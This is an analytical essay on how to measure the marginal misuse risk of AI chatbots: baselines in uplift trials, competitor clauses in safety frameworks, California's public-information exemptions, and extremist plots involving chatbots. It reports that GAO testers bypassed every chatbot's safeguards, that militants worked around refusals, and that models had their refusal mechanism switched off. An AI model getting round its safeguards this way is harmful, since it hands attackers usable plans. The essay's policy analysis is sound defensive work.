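Kapoor and colleagues tried the procedure on two kinds of misuse. In February 2024, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had long used automated tools to do this and defenders could use AI to find the same flaws first. The models have improved enormously since then. For fake sexual images of real people, the researchers judged the marginal risk to be considerable. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open image models let people without any skill make them of a particular person, and the available defences were weak. Both harms were possible without AI, but the claim that people can find the same thing elsewhere belongs to the second of the procedure's six steps.

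Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their procedure and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. They acknowledge that the procedure does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks and cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers using it may choose as their baseline either the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as the same model released with restrictions, provided they ask how well those restrictions work in practice.

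### Seven possible baselines

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Printed books | The combined effect of the internet and AI | Hardly anyone has only books |
| Search without AI | What AI adds to the channel critics usually mention | Few people search this way now |
| Search as it now is | What someone loses by leaving a chatbot for a search page | Search companies can change their AI answers at any time |
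| The company's older models | What a new release changes | Earlier increases in risk drop out of the count |
| Competitors' models | What one company's controls achieve alone | Outsiders know little about competitors' safeguards |
| Open-weight models | What controls achieve if people can download an alternative | Some people can't run the best ones |
| An expert's help | How close the model comes to a human teacher | Few attackers have a willing expert |

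How weak the open-weight baseline is depends on who is seeking the information. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026) point out that running and modifying the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill, so they expect misuse of these models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. A frontier open-weight model is a fair baseline for such a group, but it may be the wrong one for a teenager with a laptop.

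In this invented example, 1,000 novices attempt a difficult laboratory project using a new model with its safeguards off, and 120 succeed. Similar groups try it with four alternatives. The last column uses the averted-harm formula and assumes that everyone a control blocks moves to the alternative in that row.

| Alternative | Successes per 1,000 | Uplift from the new model | Harm averted by a control |
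|---|---|---|---|
| Printed books | 10 | 12 | 92% |
| Search without AI | 40 | 3 | 67% |
| An open-weight model | 100 | 1.2 | 17% |
| An expert tutor | 240 | 0.5 | −100% |

The new model is the same in every row. Its maker could accurately advertise a twelvefold improvement to customers and report very little added risk to a regulator. The report to the regulator would also be hard to challenge, because a trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 10% and 12%. A company that compares its model with a recent rival in a trial of ordinary size will therefore usually find no significant uplift.

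The −100% in the last row means a control would double the harm if every blocked person then found an expert willing to teach them. Since that won't happen, the row is useful only for judging the model as a teacher. The other rows are also too simple, because blocked people would not all do the same thing. If 60% of them used search without AI, 10% used the open-weight model and 30% gave up, 34 in 1,000 would succeed and the control would avert 72% of the harm. The right baseline for the displacement question is the real mixture of these choices, but its proportions are unknown, so any single baseline is a stand-in for it.

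Ratios can mislead even with a sensible baseline. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose dividing people's performance with AI by their performance with conventional tools. If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a sign that the model has made something newly possible and needs the closest scrutiny. But a small sample can also produce zero successes. If only 50 people in the invented example had used printed books, which work for one person in a hundred, there would have been about a 60% chance that none succeeded.

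In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues (2024) prefer to state increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For the same reason, a threefold uplift on a task that almost nobody attempts could matter less than a small uplift on a common one.

### What the control groups could use

The main trials of novices used search without AI as their baseline, which took the researchers some effort to create. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI summaries, made forums read-only, and barred both groups from studying the tasks at home. In Scale AI's study, Zhang and colleagues had the internet group use Google's "Web" tab to avoid the AI summary. The experts who provided a second comparison also had to work without chatbots or colleagues.

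Researchers who study harmless tasks impose similar rules. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a trial in which people tried to reproduce published research results with or without an AI agent. Those without the agent could use documentation and programming forums, but had to add "-ai" to every Google search to suppress the AI summaries.

There are good reasons for these restrictions. If both groups can read AI answers, a small difference between them may mean only that both had AI. A baseline without AI also stays much the same from year to year, so researchers who repeat a trial with a newer model can attribute most of any change to the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists unauthorised AI use by the control group as a threat to such trials. Four of Active Site's 76 internet users admitted to occasional AI use, but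 excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues logged chatbot use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They thought cheating unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks were paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. That pay arrangement also gave participants less reason to try hard.

The drawback is that few people now search without AI, as the control groups did, because Google answers so many questions with an AI summary. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving the control group the tools that people typically have, so that the comparison doesn't artificially lower the group's performance. If Google's AI would answer a question that a chatbot refuses, trials that hide the summary exaggerate the effect of the refusal. If Google withholds summaries on dangerous subjects, search without AI is still the right baseline for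 those subjects. The trials can't show which is true when someone openly asks how to make a weapon.

The ban on posting also removed part of what an older channel offers, since someone who asks a forum about a failed attempt may get advice specific to that attempt, as they would from a chatbot. Hong and colleagues wanted to imitate a novice working without help from other people, which is a reasonable model of an attacker who fears exposure. But for someone in a sympathetic online group, the internet would be a stronger alternative to a chatbot than Active Site's results suggest.

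Adding a third group to a study could settle part of this. Some participants would use search as it now is, some would use search without AI, and some would use a chatbot. The difference between the first two groups would show how much of a chatbot's help the search page already provides. Companies would also have to say whether "unaided" performance means search with or without AI. According to *Principles and Guidelines*, many capability thresholds refer to an increase in what people can do but do not specify whether those people already have AI. Researchers also disagree about what "uplift" means. RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while OpenAI has used it for a model's improvement over an earlier version.

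### Guarded against unguarded

The internet groups in these trials had no chatbot at all, whereas a person whom a chatbot refuses loses only certain answers. To measure a control's effect, researchers would have to give two groups the internet and the same model, with safeguards for only one group. When the guarded model refused a question, people could rephrase it, turn to a search engine or give up. The difference between the groups' results would reflect all of these reactions, so researchers would not need separate figures for uplift and the switching share.

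In the invented example, 120 in 1,000 people succeeded with the unguarded model and 40 with search alone. If 55 succeed with the guarded model, the control prevents 65 of the 120 successes, or 54%. Using search alone as the baseline gives 67%, which is too high because it ignores the help the guarded model still gives. If 110 succeed with the guarded model, the control prevents only 10 successes, even though the unguarded model triples the success rate of search alone. Critics would then be right that the control achieved little, but the cause would be a weak filter rather than the availability of older sources.

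Few researchers have made this comparison. Among the weapons-related trials already described, only Anthropic's small test of Claude 3 included both a guarded and an unguarded model. Active Site tested only unguarded models, and Scale AI tested only guarded ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend testing people alone, AI alone and people with AI, but even that design would not show what the safeguards contribute.

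In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities, McCaslin and colleagues (2025) say that developers should ideally test models both with and without safeguards. The standard does not cover trials with human participants. It also notes that models with safeguards have sometimes scored higher than versions without them. The extra training that makes a model purely helpful may damage its other abilities. In a human trial, such damage would give the unguarded group a worse model and make the control look less effective than it is.

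Such a trial also faces practical obstacles. For a proprietary model, only the company can supply the unguarded version. Researchers also have to use harmless tasks, which a well-targeted filter would not block, so they would need a substitute filter that treats the practice task as forbidden. Payment would keep volunteers trying after a refusal, so the trial might still understate what the control prevents.

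The researchers would also have to decide whether the guarded group could use other companies' models. Forbidding these models would test the critics' claim about older channels, while allowing them would show what one company's control achieves when unguarded AI is available. Researchers could then estimate the effect of sideways displacement from the difference between the two results.

### Before AI or after it

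Companies must also choose a date for their baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a *pre-AI baseline*, a world without modern AI systems, from a *post-AI baseline*, which includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used.

A pre-AI baseline is more stable but harder to keep realistic. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each stage of an attack without language models, using past incidents, statistics and expert judgement, so that analysts can work out what AI adds. Those incidents become a less reliable guide each year to what people would do without AI, because fewer new attackers will have worked without it.

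In a 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, described the tradeoff between fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear, but it could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. A baseline that moves with the market avoids this problem but allows "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up. Some companies combined the two. Anthropic's policy at the time used a fixed 2023 baseline to judge how dangerous a model was before safeguards, but allowed the company to reconsider its safeguards if a competitor's were weaker.

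Risk creep is also known as the "boiling frog" problem. If each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before it, the total rises by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63). A company that tolerates increases of up to 10% over the latest model would approve all ten, while one that measured from the original level would reject the second, which would bring the total increase to 10.25%. A company could also get one large improvement past the latest-model standard by dividing it into several smaller releases. The ten releases could even come from ten companies, none of which had done anything that looked reckless.

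This arithmetic is a reason to track the total risk, but it does not prove that the total is too high, since a tiny risk is still tiny after a 63% increase. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Each baseline suits a different decision about controls. In the invented example, suppose two companies offer equally capable models and anyone blocked from one moves to the other. A company that adds safeguards alone prevents no harm, but if both add them and everyone turns to search without AI, they prevent 67% of the harm. A post-AI baseline correctly describes the choice facing one company, but if both companies rely on it, neither will act. A government deciding whether to require safeguards from both needs the pre-AI baseline.

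### Clauses about competitors

Several companies have written post-AI baselines into their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for handling severe risks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 organisations with such frameworks as of October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models.

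OpenAI's version was the most detailed. If another developer released a highly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could relax its own only after rigorously confirming the facts and judging that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 allowed a similar step on the ground that the increase in risk attributable to Anthropic "would be small". If it took that step, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government for regulation.

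Meta counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this means that if two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would reach the threshold, because neither would be necessary for the catastrophe. Microsoft considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models. Amazon compared its models with public research and existing tools "such as internet search". That is close to the comparison the critics make, and it may not have included competitors' models.

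Google DeepMind's position was less clear. According to Williams and colleagues, in September 2025 it removed a sentence from its safety framework that made its adoption of safeguards depend on what other companies did. The new version still allowed weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that this version also let the company justify releasing a model by comparing its risk with that of competitors' models. The evaluation lowered the company's score for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

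Companies revise these documents often. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with one that separates the measures it will take regardless of what other companies do from those it recommends for the whole industry. This is another way to deal with the same problem, because a company that expects its rivals to ignore a safeguard can recommend it without committing to it.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons for their clauses. Both argued that their safeguards can do less to reduce the total risk when a similar model is available without equivalent ones. Williams and colleagues suspect that cost also matters, though none of the frameworks mentions it. The companies' argument is the critics' claim about libraries applied to rival chatbots, and it is more persuasive here because a rival chatbot is a much closer substitute than a library.

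A baseline that includes a rival's model is still easy to misapply. A company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, which is difficult when it can be unsure how dangerous its own is, as Anthropic was about Claude Opus 4. The company must also judge safeguards that the rival may keep secret, and it has a commercial reason to conclude that they are weak.

Even an accurate assessment would not be enough. Williams and colleagues argue that misuse would stay at the same level only if attackers knew about the riskier model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. An attacker may never have heard of an obscure open-weight model, or may be unable to run it. If a famous chatbot then drops its safeguards, that person gets help they would not otherwise have found. In terms of the averted-harm formula, these clauses rest on the assumption that nearly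 everyone a control blocks reaches an equally capable unguarded AI. The records of blocked websites and banned communities do little to support that assumption.

The clauses make even less sense for harms that users don't seek. A chatbot that encourages suicide or gives bad medical advice does more damage the more people use it, so a second unsafe chatbot adds to the harm of the first.

Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that if companies allow for the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. Other industries tend to avoid this. Williams and colleagues note that one principle used in European transport requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. In American aviation, an airline could hardly justify skipping maintenance by citing a competitor's crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration,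 not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

Courts may not accept the reasoning either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who fell ill after working at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, yet some legal systems would hold all of the operators liable.

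The GovAI brief gives no example of a company that has lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI's conditions would be hard to meet if the company took them seriously. But a promise to stay more protective than the least careful competitor guarantees little more protection than that competitor offers, and it would allow standards to fall a little with each new release.

### Exemptions for public information

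Legislators have faced the same choice. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against "critical harm". Its definition excluded harm from information that was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the models the bill covered. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model" (a large, general-purpose AI model like those behind today's chatbots).

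Both exemptions put the critics' argument into legal language, and the differences in wording matter most when a chatbot assembles an answer from scattered facts. Suppose it draws on a dozen freely available scientific papers to write one plan suited to the user's equipment. SB 1047's wording would have supported a developer who argued that every fact in the plan was public, but also opponents who replied that the plan itself was information an ordinary person could not reasonably have found.

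SB 53 gives the developer a weaker case. The exemption probably does not cover a plan that the chatbot synthesizes from a dozen papers, because the papers do not contain the plan in substantially similar form. It is even less likely to cover advice about what went wrong with a particular user's experiment, since no public source would contain that advice. It would cover a chatbot's repetition of a page from an online manual. The law therefore treats copying public information differently from combining it, roughly as defenders of AI controls distinguish a search engine from a chatbot.

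SB 53 also excludes other foundation models as sources, so a developer can't use this exemption by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. On this point the law uses something close to a pre-AI baseline. If someone posts a chatbot's answer on a website, however, a developer might argue that the website is a public source. SB 53 is more lenient than the vetoed bill in another respect, because it drops the reference to an ordinary person. A complete set of instructions in an obscure thesis might count as publicly accessible even if no novice would find it.

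These exemptions limit what developers must plan for and report. A company can still refuse to repeat public information, and federal law still forbids teaching bomb-making with criminal intent, even if the recipe is public.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, by contrast, had no exemption for public information. When another person caused the harm, the developer would be responsible only if its activities were a "substantial factor", the person's conduct was foreseeable, and better design or safeguards could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The last condition would make displacement indirectly relevant, because a developer could argue that the attacker would have found the same help in a library. Before signing the act that December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, which deals with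 public information in its definition of risk.

Developers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to protect their most capable models from theft. The code explicitly exempts any model that is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This is a post-AI baseline, and it makes sense for theft because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether a developer may make the same kind of comparison when deciding how well it must guard its own model against misuse.

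## Known plots and government tests involving chatbots

Police files, company reports and interviews with former militants cover people who wanted to cause harm, unlike the volunteers in the trials. These sources show that some attackers have used chatbots, but they provide much weaker evidence about what the same people got from search engines, manuals or friends.

In October 2026, the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, by Thomas Renard, Joana Cook and Uljana Vlagyimirova. The paper reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, and examines twelve. The researchers set aside propaganda, which many extremists already make with AI, and focused on whether AI had played a part in operations.

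Outsiders often know very little about such cases. In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager whom they suspected of planning a school attack for extremist reasons. They alleged that the teenager had used AI in the suspected planning, but two months later most details were still secret. Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether a chatbot refused any requests or whether the teenager also used Google.

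A collection that includes only plots involving AI can't show how common AI is among all plots. That would take a count of all plots over the same months, including those planned with search engines and books. The collection also can't show whether chatbots made the plots more dangerous, because it has no similar plots without AI for comparison.

The number of cases also depends on the definition. Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, has a tracker that includes other kinds of mass violence. It lists more than 30 public cases in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to a July notice from Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The deaths occurred in attacks whose planners had used AI, but some or all of the victims might have died even if every chatbot had refused.

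### What the chatbots supplied

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel. He was the only person who died. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, investigators' logs showed that he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and had warned him against illegal activity. If that is right, he could have found the same information with a search engine, though perhaps more slowly. Few people who ask a chatbot about explosives have had special forces training.

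Federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying a large quantity of an explosive ingredient to an associate who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. According to the FBI's affidavit, records from an AI chat program showed that the bomber had researched explosives shortly before Park came to stay with him. Park died in custody that June, so no trial tested this account. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't establish how much the chatbot added to what the two men already knew or could have taught each other.

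In the same month, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. The Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that the attacker had allegedly used a chatbot to produce a manifesto and a plan, and ASIS International says the attacker had spent months refining them with it. Stabbing someone takes almost no technical knowledge, so the chatbot probably didn't supply any facts the attacker couldn't have found in a local library. It helped with writing and revising, which a search engine can't do.

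In an earlier British case, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had discussed the plan with a chatbot that he regarded as his girlfriend, and it had responded with encouragement.

The critics' claim fits the two bombings better than the other two cases. Books and websites contain information about explosives, but the closest older equivalent to a chatbot that edits a manifesto or praises an assassin is a sympathetic person. Some forums have many such people, but anyone who turned to one would have to reveal the plan to a stranger, who might be a police officer.

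In many cases, even the chatbot's contribution is uncertain. Black Eagle Group's *Intelligence Brief // THREAT-INTEL-2026-004* (2026), a private assessment based on only three cases, notes that public records include the suspects' questions but not the chatbot's answers. A question about explosives is good evidence of intent, but without the answer it isn't evidence that the chatbot helped, because the chatbot may have refused or given instructions that would have failed.

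### Armed groups

The most detailed account of AI use by an organised group comes from northeast Nigeria. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram. They said both of its main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactics and security, and to review missions afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. One former member told Juelich that they used it "a lot". ADF Magazine reports that the tools included ChatGPT, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, and that the group had specialised units and internal training for using them.

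The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another fighter as saying, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." The fighter was comparing AI with trial and error on explosives, which is a much worse alternative than a search engine. If some members would go back to trial and error without a chatbot, an effective refusal would set them back more than the lack of AI set back the internet-only groups in the uplift trials. But Boko Haram had been fighting for more than a decade before ChatGPT existed, so it clearly had other ways to learn.

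Even with AI, the fighters sometimes had to rely on trial and error. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes one faction that used AI to work out how to copy motorcycle jumps from a film so that its fighters could clear trenches. Eighteen of them died in training and eight made the jump. Juelich describes the group's use of AI as conventional so far, although some former members said it had once considered weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

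These are the recollections of former members, who may have reasons to exaggerate or play down what the armed group could do. The interviews are good evidence that the group used chatbots regularly, but poor evidence of how many more people it killed as a result.

Claude users in Yemeni territory held by Houthi rebels tried to develop advanced missiles, according to SecurityWeek's *Users in Houthi-Held Yemen Tried to Develop Advanced Weapons With AI* (2026). Their test of a guided rocket failed, and Anthropic said they never fielded a working device. The company disclosed the case in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The project may have failed because Anthropic intervened, because Claude's help was inadequate or because guided rockets are hard to build. The failed test alone doesn't show which explanation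 is right, and each has different implications for what the users could have achieved with textbooks.

### The GAO's covert tests

In the spring of 2026, the GAO posed as an attacker to see what the leading chatbots would provide. It chose two scenarios with help from experts: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid. It then randomly assigned two of the four most used platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to each scenario. The published results don't identify which platform produced which plan.

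All four produced information that GAO judged usable in an attack. The two bomb plans named a specific building, date and time. The two grid plans named particular substations, one for a drone attack and the other for an attack with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours, though GAO cautioned that the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. The prompts triggered safeguards on every platform, but GAO's testers bypassed them every time.

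GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including, according to ABC News, the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. This is stricter than judging whether an answer sounds convincing, but nobody built or detonated anything, so the tests don't measure how often a real attacker following the plans would succeed. Investigators also tested each platform only once. Random assignment kept them from matching a chatbot with the scenario it was most likely to fail, but four single tests are far too few to rank the companies. All four companies told GAO they had since improved their models and safeguards.

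Both sides of the displacement dispute can use GAO's statement that the information was not new but took hours to assemble, not weeks or months. Zuckerberg's retort that the facts are on the internet is supported by the information not being new, while the shorter assembly time supports the defenders, who say that putting the facts together is most of the work.

The evidence for the second part is weaker. GAO's summary of its method doesn't mention any testers who planned the same attacks with only a search engine, so "weeks or months" appears to be a judgement rather than a measurement. In some of the uplift trials that had an internet-only group, that group did nearly as well as the AI group. GAO could have made this comparison by giving a second team the same scenarios, a search engine and a deadline.

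If the estimate is about right, though, the delay could prevent a good deal of harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plotter using older channels needs eight weeks to assemble a plan, and that 10% of the remaining plotters give up or get caught each week. About 43% would remain after eight weeks (0.9^8 ≈ 0.43). If a chatbot would have given all of them an equally good plan in a day, an effective refusal would avert about 57% of the harm, even though everyone switched to older channels and every fact was available there. The benefit would be smaller if plotters needed those eight weeks anyway to get money and materials, because they could do their research at the same time.

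### After a refusal or a ban

The critics' argument overlooks people who keep trying the same chatbot after it refuses, as GAO's testers did. The former Boko Haram members also described working around safeguards. If someone succeeds this way, the control has failed even though they haven't moved to another channel. In the averted-harm formula, such people belong with those who reach an equally capable unguarded AI, because they get the same help. A weak refusal can therefore appear to cause little displacement simply because people don't need to leave.

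Persistence has drawbacks for the user, however. GAO's prompts led to refusals, removed answers or suspended accounts, and a real attacker, unlike GAO's testers, would also have to worry about whether the company had called the police.

In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account linked to Jesse Van Rootselaar because of concerns about violent activity. It did not tell the police because, it said, nothing pointed to an imminent attack. Eight months later, Van Rootselaar killed eight people at her home and a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, as GMA Network reported.

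The ban did not make Van Rootselaar give up violence, but that doesn't show displacement to an older channel, which would require evidence that she turned to search engines, forums or books for help that ChatGPT had withheld. A shooting also depends far more on having a gun than on having instructions. The case bears more directly on the argument that companies should keep dangerous users where they can see them. OpenAI saw enough to ban the account, but that information could protect people only if someone acted on it.

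Reporting every such user would also create problems. If a company banned 10,000 accounts for violent content and five belonged to future attackers (both figures are invented), the police would receive 2,000 reports for each attacker. The police could not investigate every report closely, and most would concern people who were angry, curious or writing fiction. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the cases in its September report with the authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the company to decide which cases to share.

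None of these cases includes a documented refusal that sent someone to a search engine or a printed manual. It could still happen, but an investigator would need both the chatbot's answers and the person's later searches to notice it, and published accounts seldom include both.

### Models without safeguards

Some evidence suggests that extremists move to less guarded AI. In April 2026, researchers from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), which works with the Department of Homeland Security, briefed members of Congress in private. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) summarises their finding that extremists are "increasingly turning to" models without safety guardrails. It doesn't give figures for how many do so or how fast the number is growing.

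NCITE asked two models for a plan to attack the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. An ordinary model refused, while one with its refusal mechanism switched off gave step-by-step instructions. The demonstration showed that models without safeguards are easy to get and will answer, but it showed less about whether the answers would work. One congressman was alarmed that such models answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but the Justice Department found in 1997 that published information had not enabled anyone to build one.

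In July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism sent over 2,300 requests based on real terrorist uses to 27 models. DW reports that 32% of the requests produced usable information. Open models stripped of their safeguards complied with almost every request.

By October, the organisation had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. In some prompts, the user began by announcing an intention to cause mass harm. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or if, across hundreds of requests, it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. Many of the failing models may therefore have refused most requests. But a user refused by one chatbot needs only one other model that will answer, and about 80 of those tested failed.

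These tests measure how many models with weaker safeguards exist, not how many people look for them. Most of the attackers and militants in the known cases seem to have used well-known chatbots with safeguards, such as ChatGPT and Grok. Perhaps they had never heard of the alternatives or didn't trust them. They may also have got enough help from the well-known chatbots that they had no reason to switch, in which case better safeguards would push more people to less guarded models.

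Anthropic's September report contains a similar hint. Apart from one case of someone copying a model's abilities, all the misuse it describes involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved the more advanced Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful hacking, so misusers may have preferred the less guarded models. But Fable and Mythos were also unavailable for part of June 2026, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

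A person refused by a leading chatbot probably loses less by switching to an unguarded model than by returning to print or search, because they can still ask follow-up questions. The answers may be worse than the leading chatbot's, since the strongest open-weight models lag some months behind.

### People who leave no file

Case files include almost no one who gave up after a chatbot refused to help. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to make a bomb and it refuses them all. Ninety drop the idea and ten turn to websites and manuals, and the police later arrest four of those ten. Everyone in the files would have switched to an older channel, so an analyst relying on them would conclude that 100% of the people refused had switched, when only 10% had. According to Black Eagle Group's brief, current intelligence does not cover people who asked AI about explosives and were blocked by its safeguards.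 The companies could see some of these people, but not what they did next.

Case files can also exaggerate the role of AI. Because chatbots are new, detectives look for them and journalists put them in headlines, whereas an attacker's Google searches are no longer news. Chatbots also leave fuller records than books or searches do. As more people use chatbots, more attackers will have used one too, so finding ChatGPT on a suspect's phone will reveal little unless the conversations concern the attack.

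Companies' reports have a different bias. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, not typical misuse, so the report can show what is possible but not how common it is. It also covers only activity that Anthropic noticed. It is unlikely to include someone who asked one question, got a refusal and closed the window, or someone who never used Claude because a less guarded model was available.

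Police could learn more from the devices they already seize by comparing the times in a suspect's chatbot log with those in the browser history. They could see whether a refusal came just before a search, a visit to a forum or the download of another model. They could also check whether the suspect had been making similar searches before the refusal, which would suggest that the refusal had not caused the later ones. Even a few dozen such timelines would be the first direct evidence of what attackers do after a chatbot refuses a request, though they would leave out everyone who gave up after the refusal.
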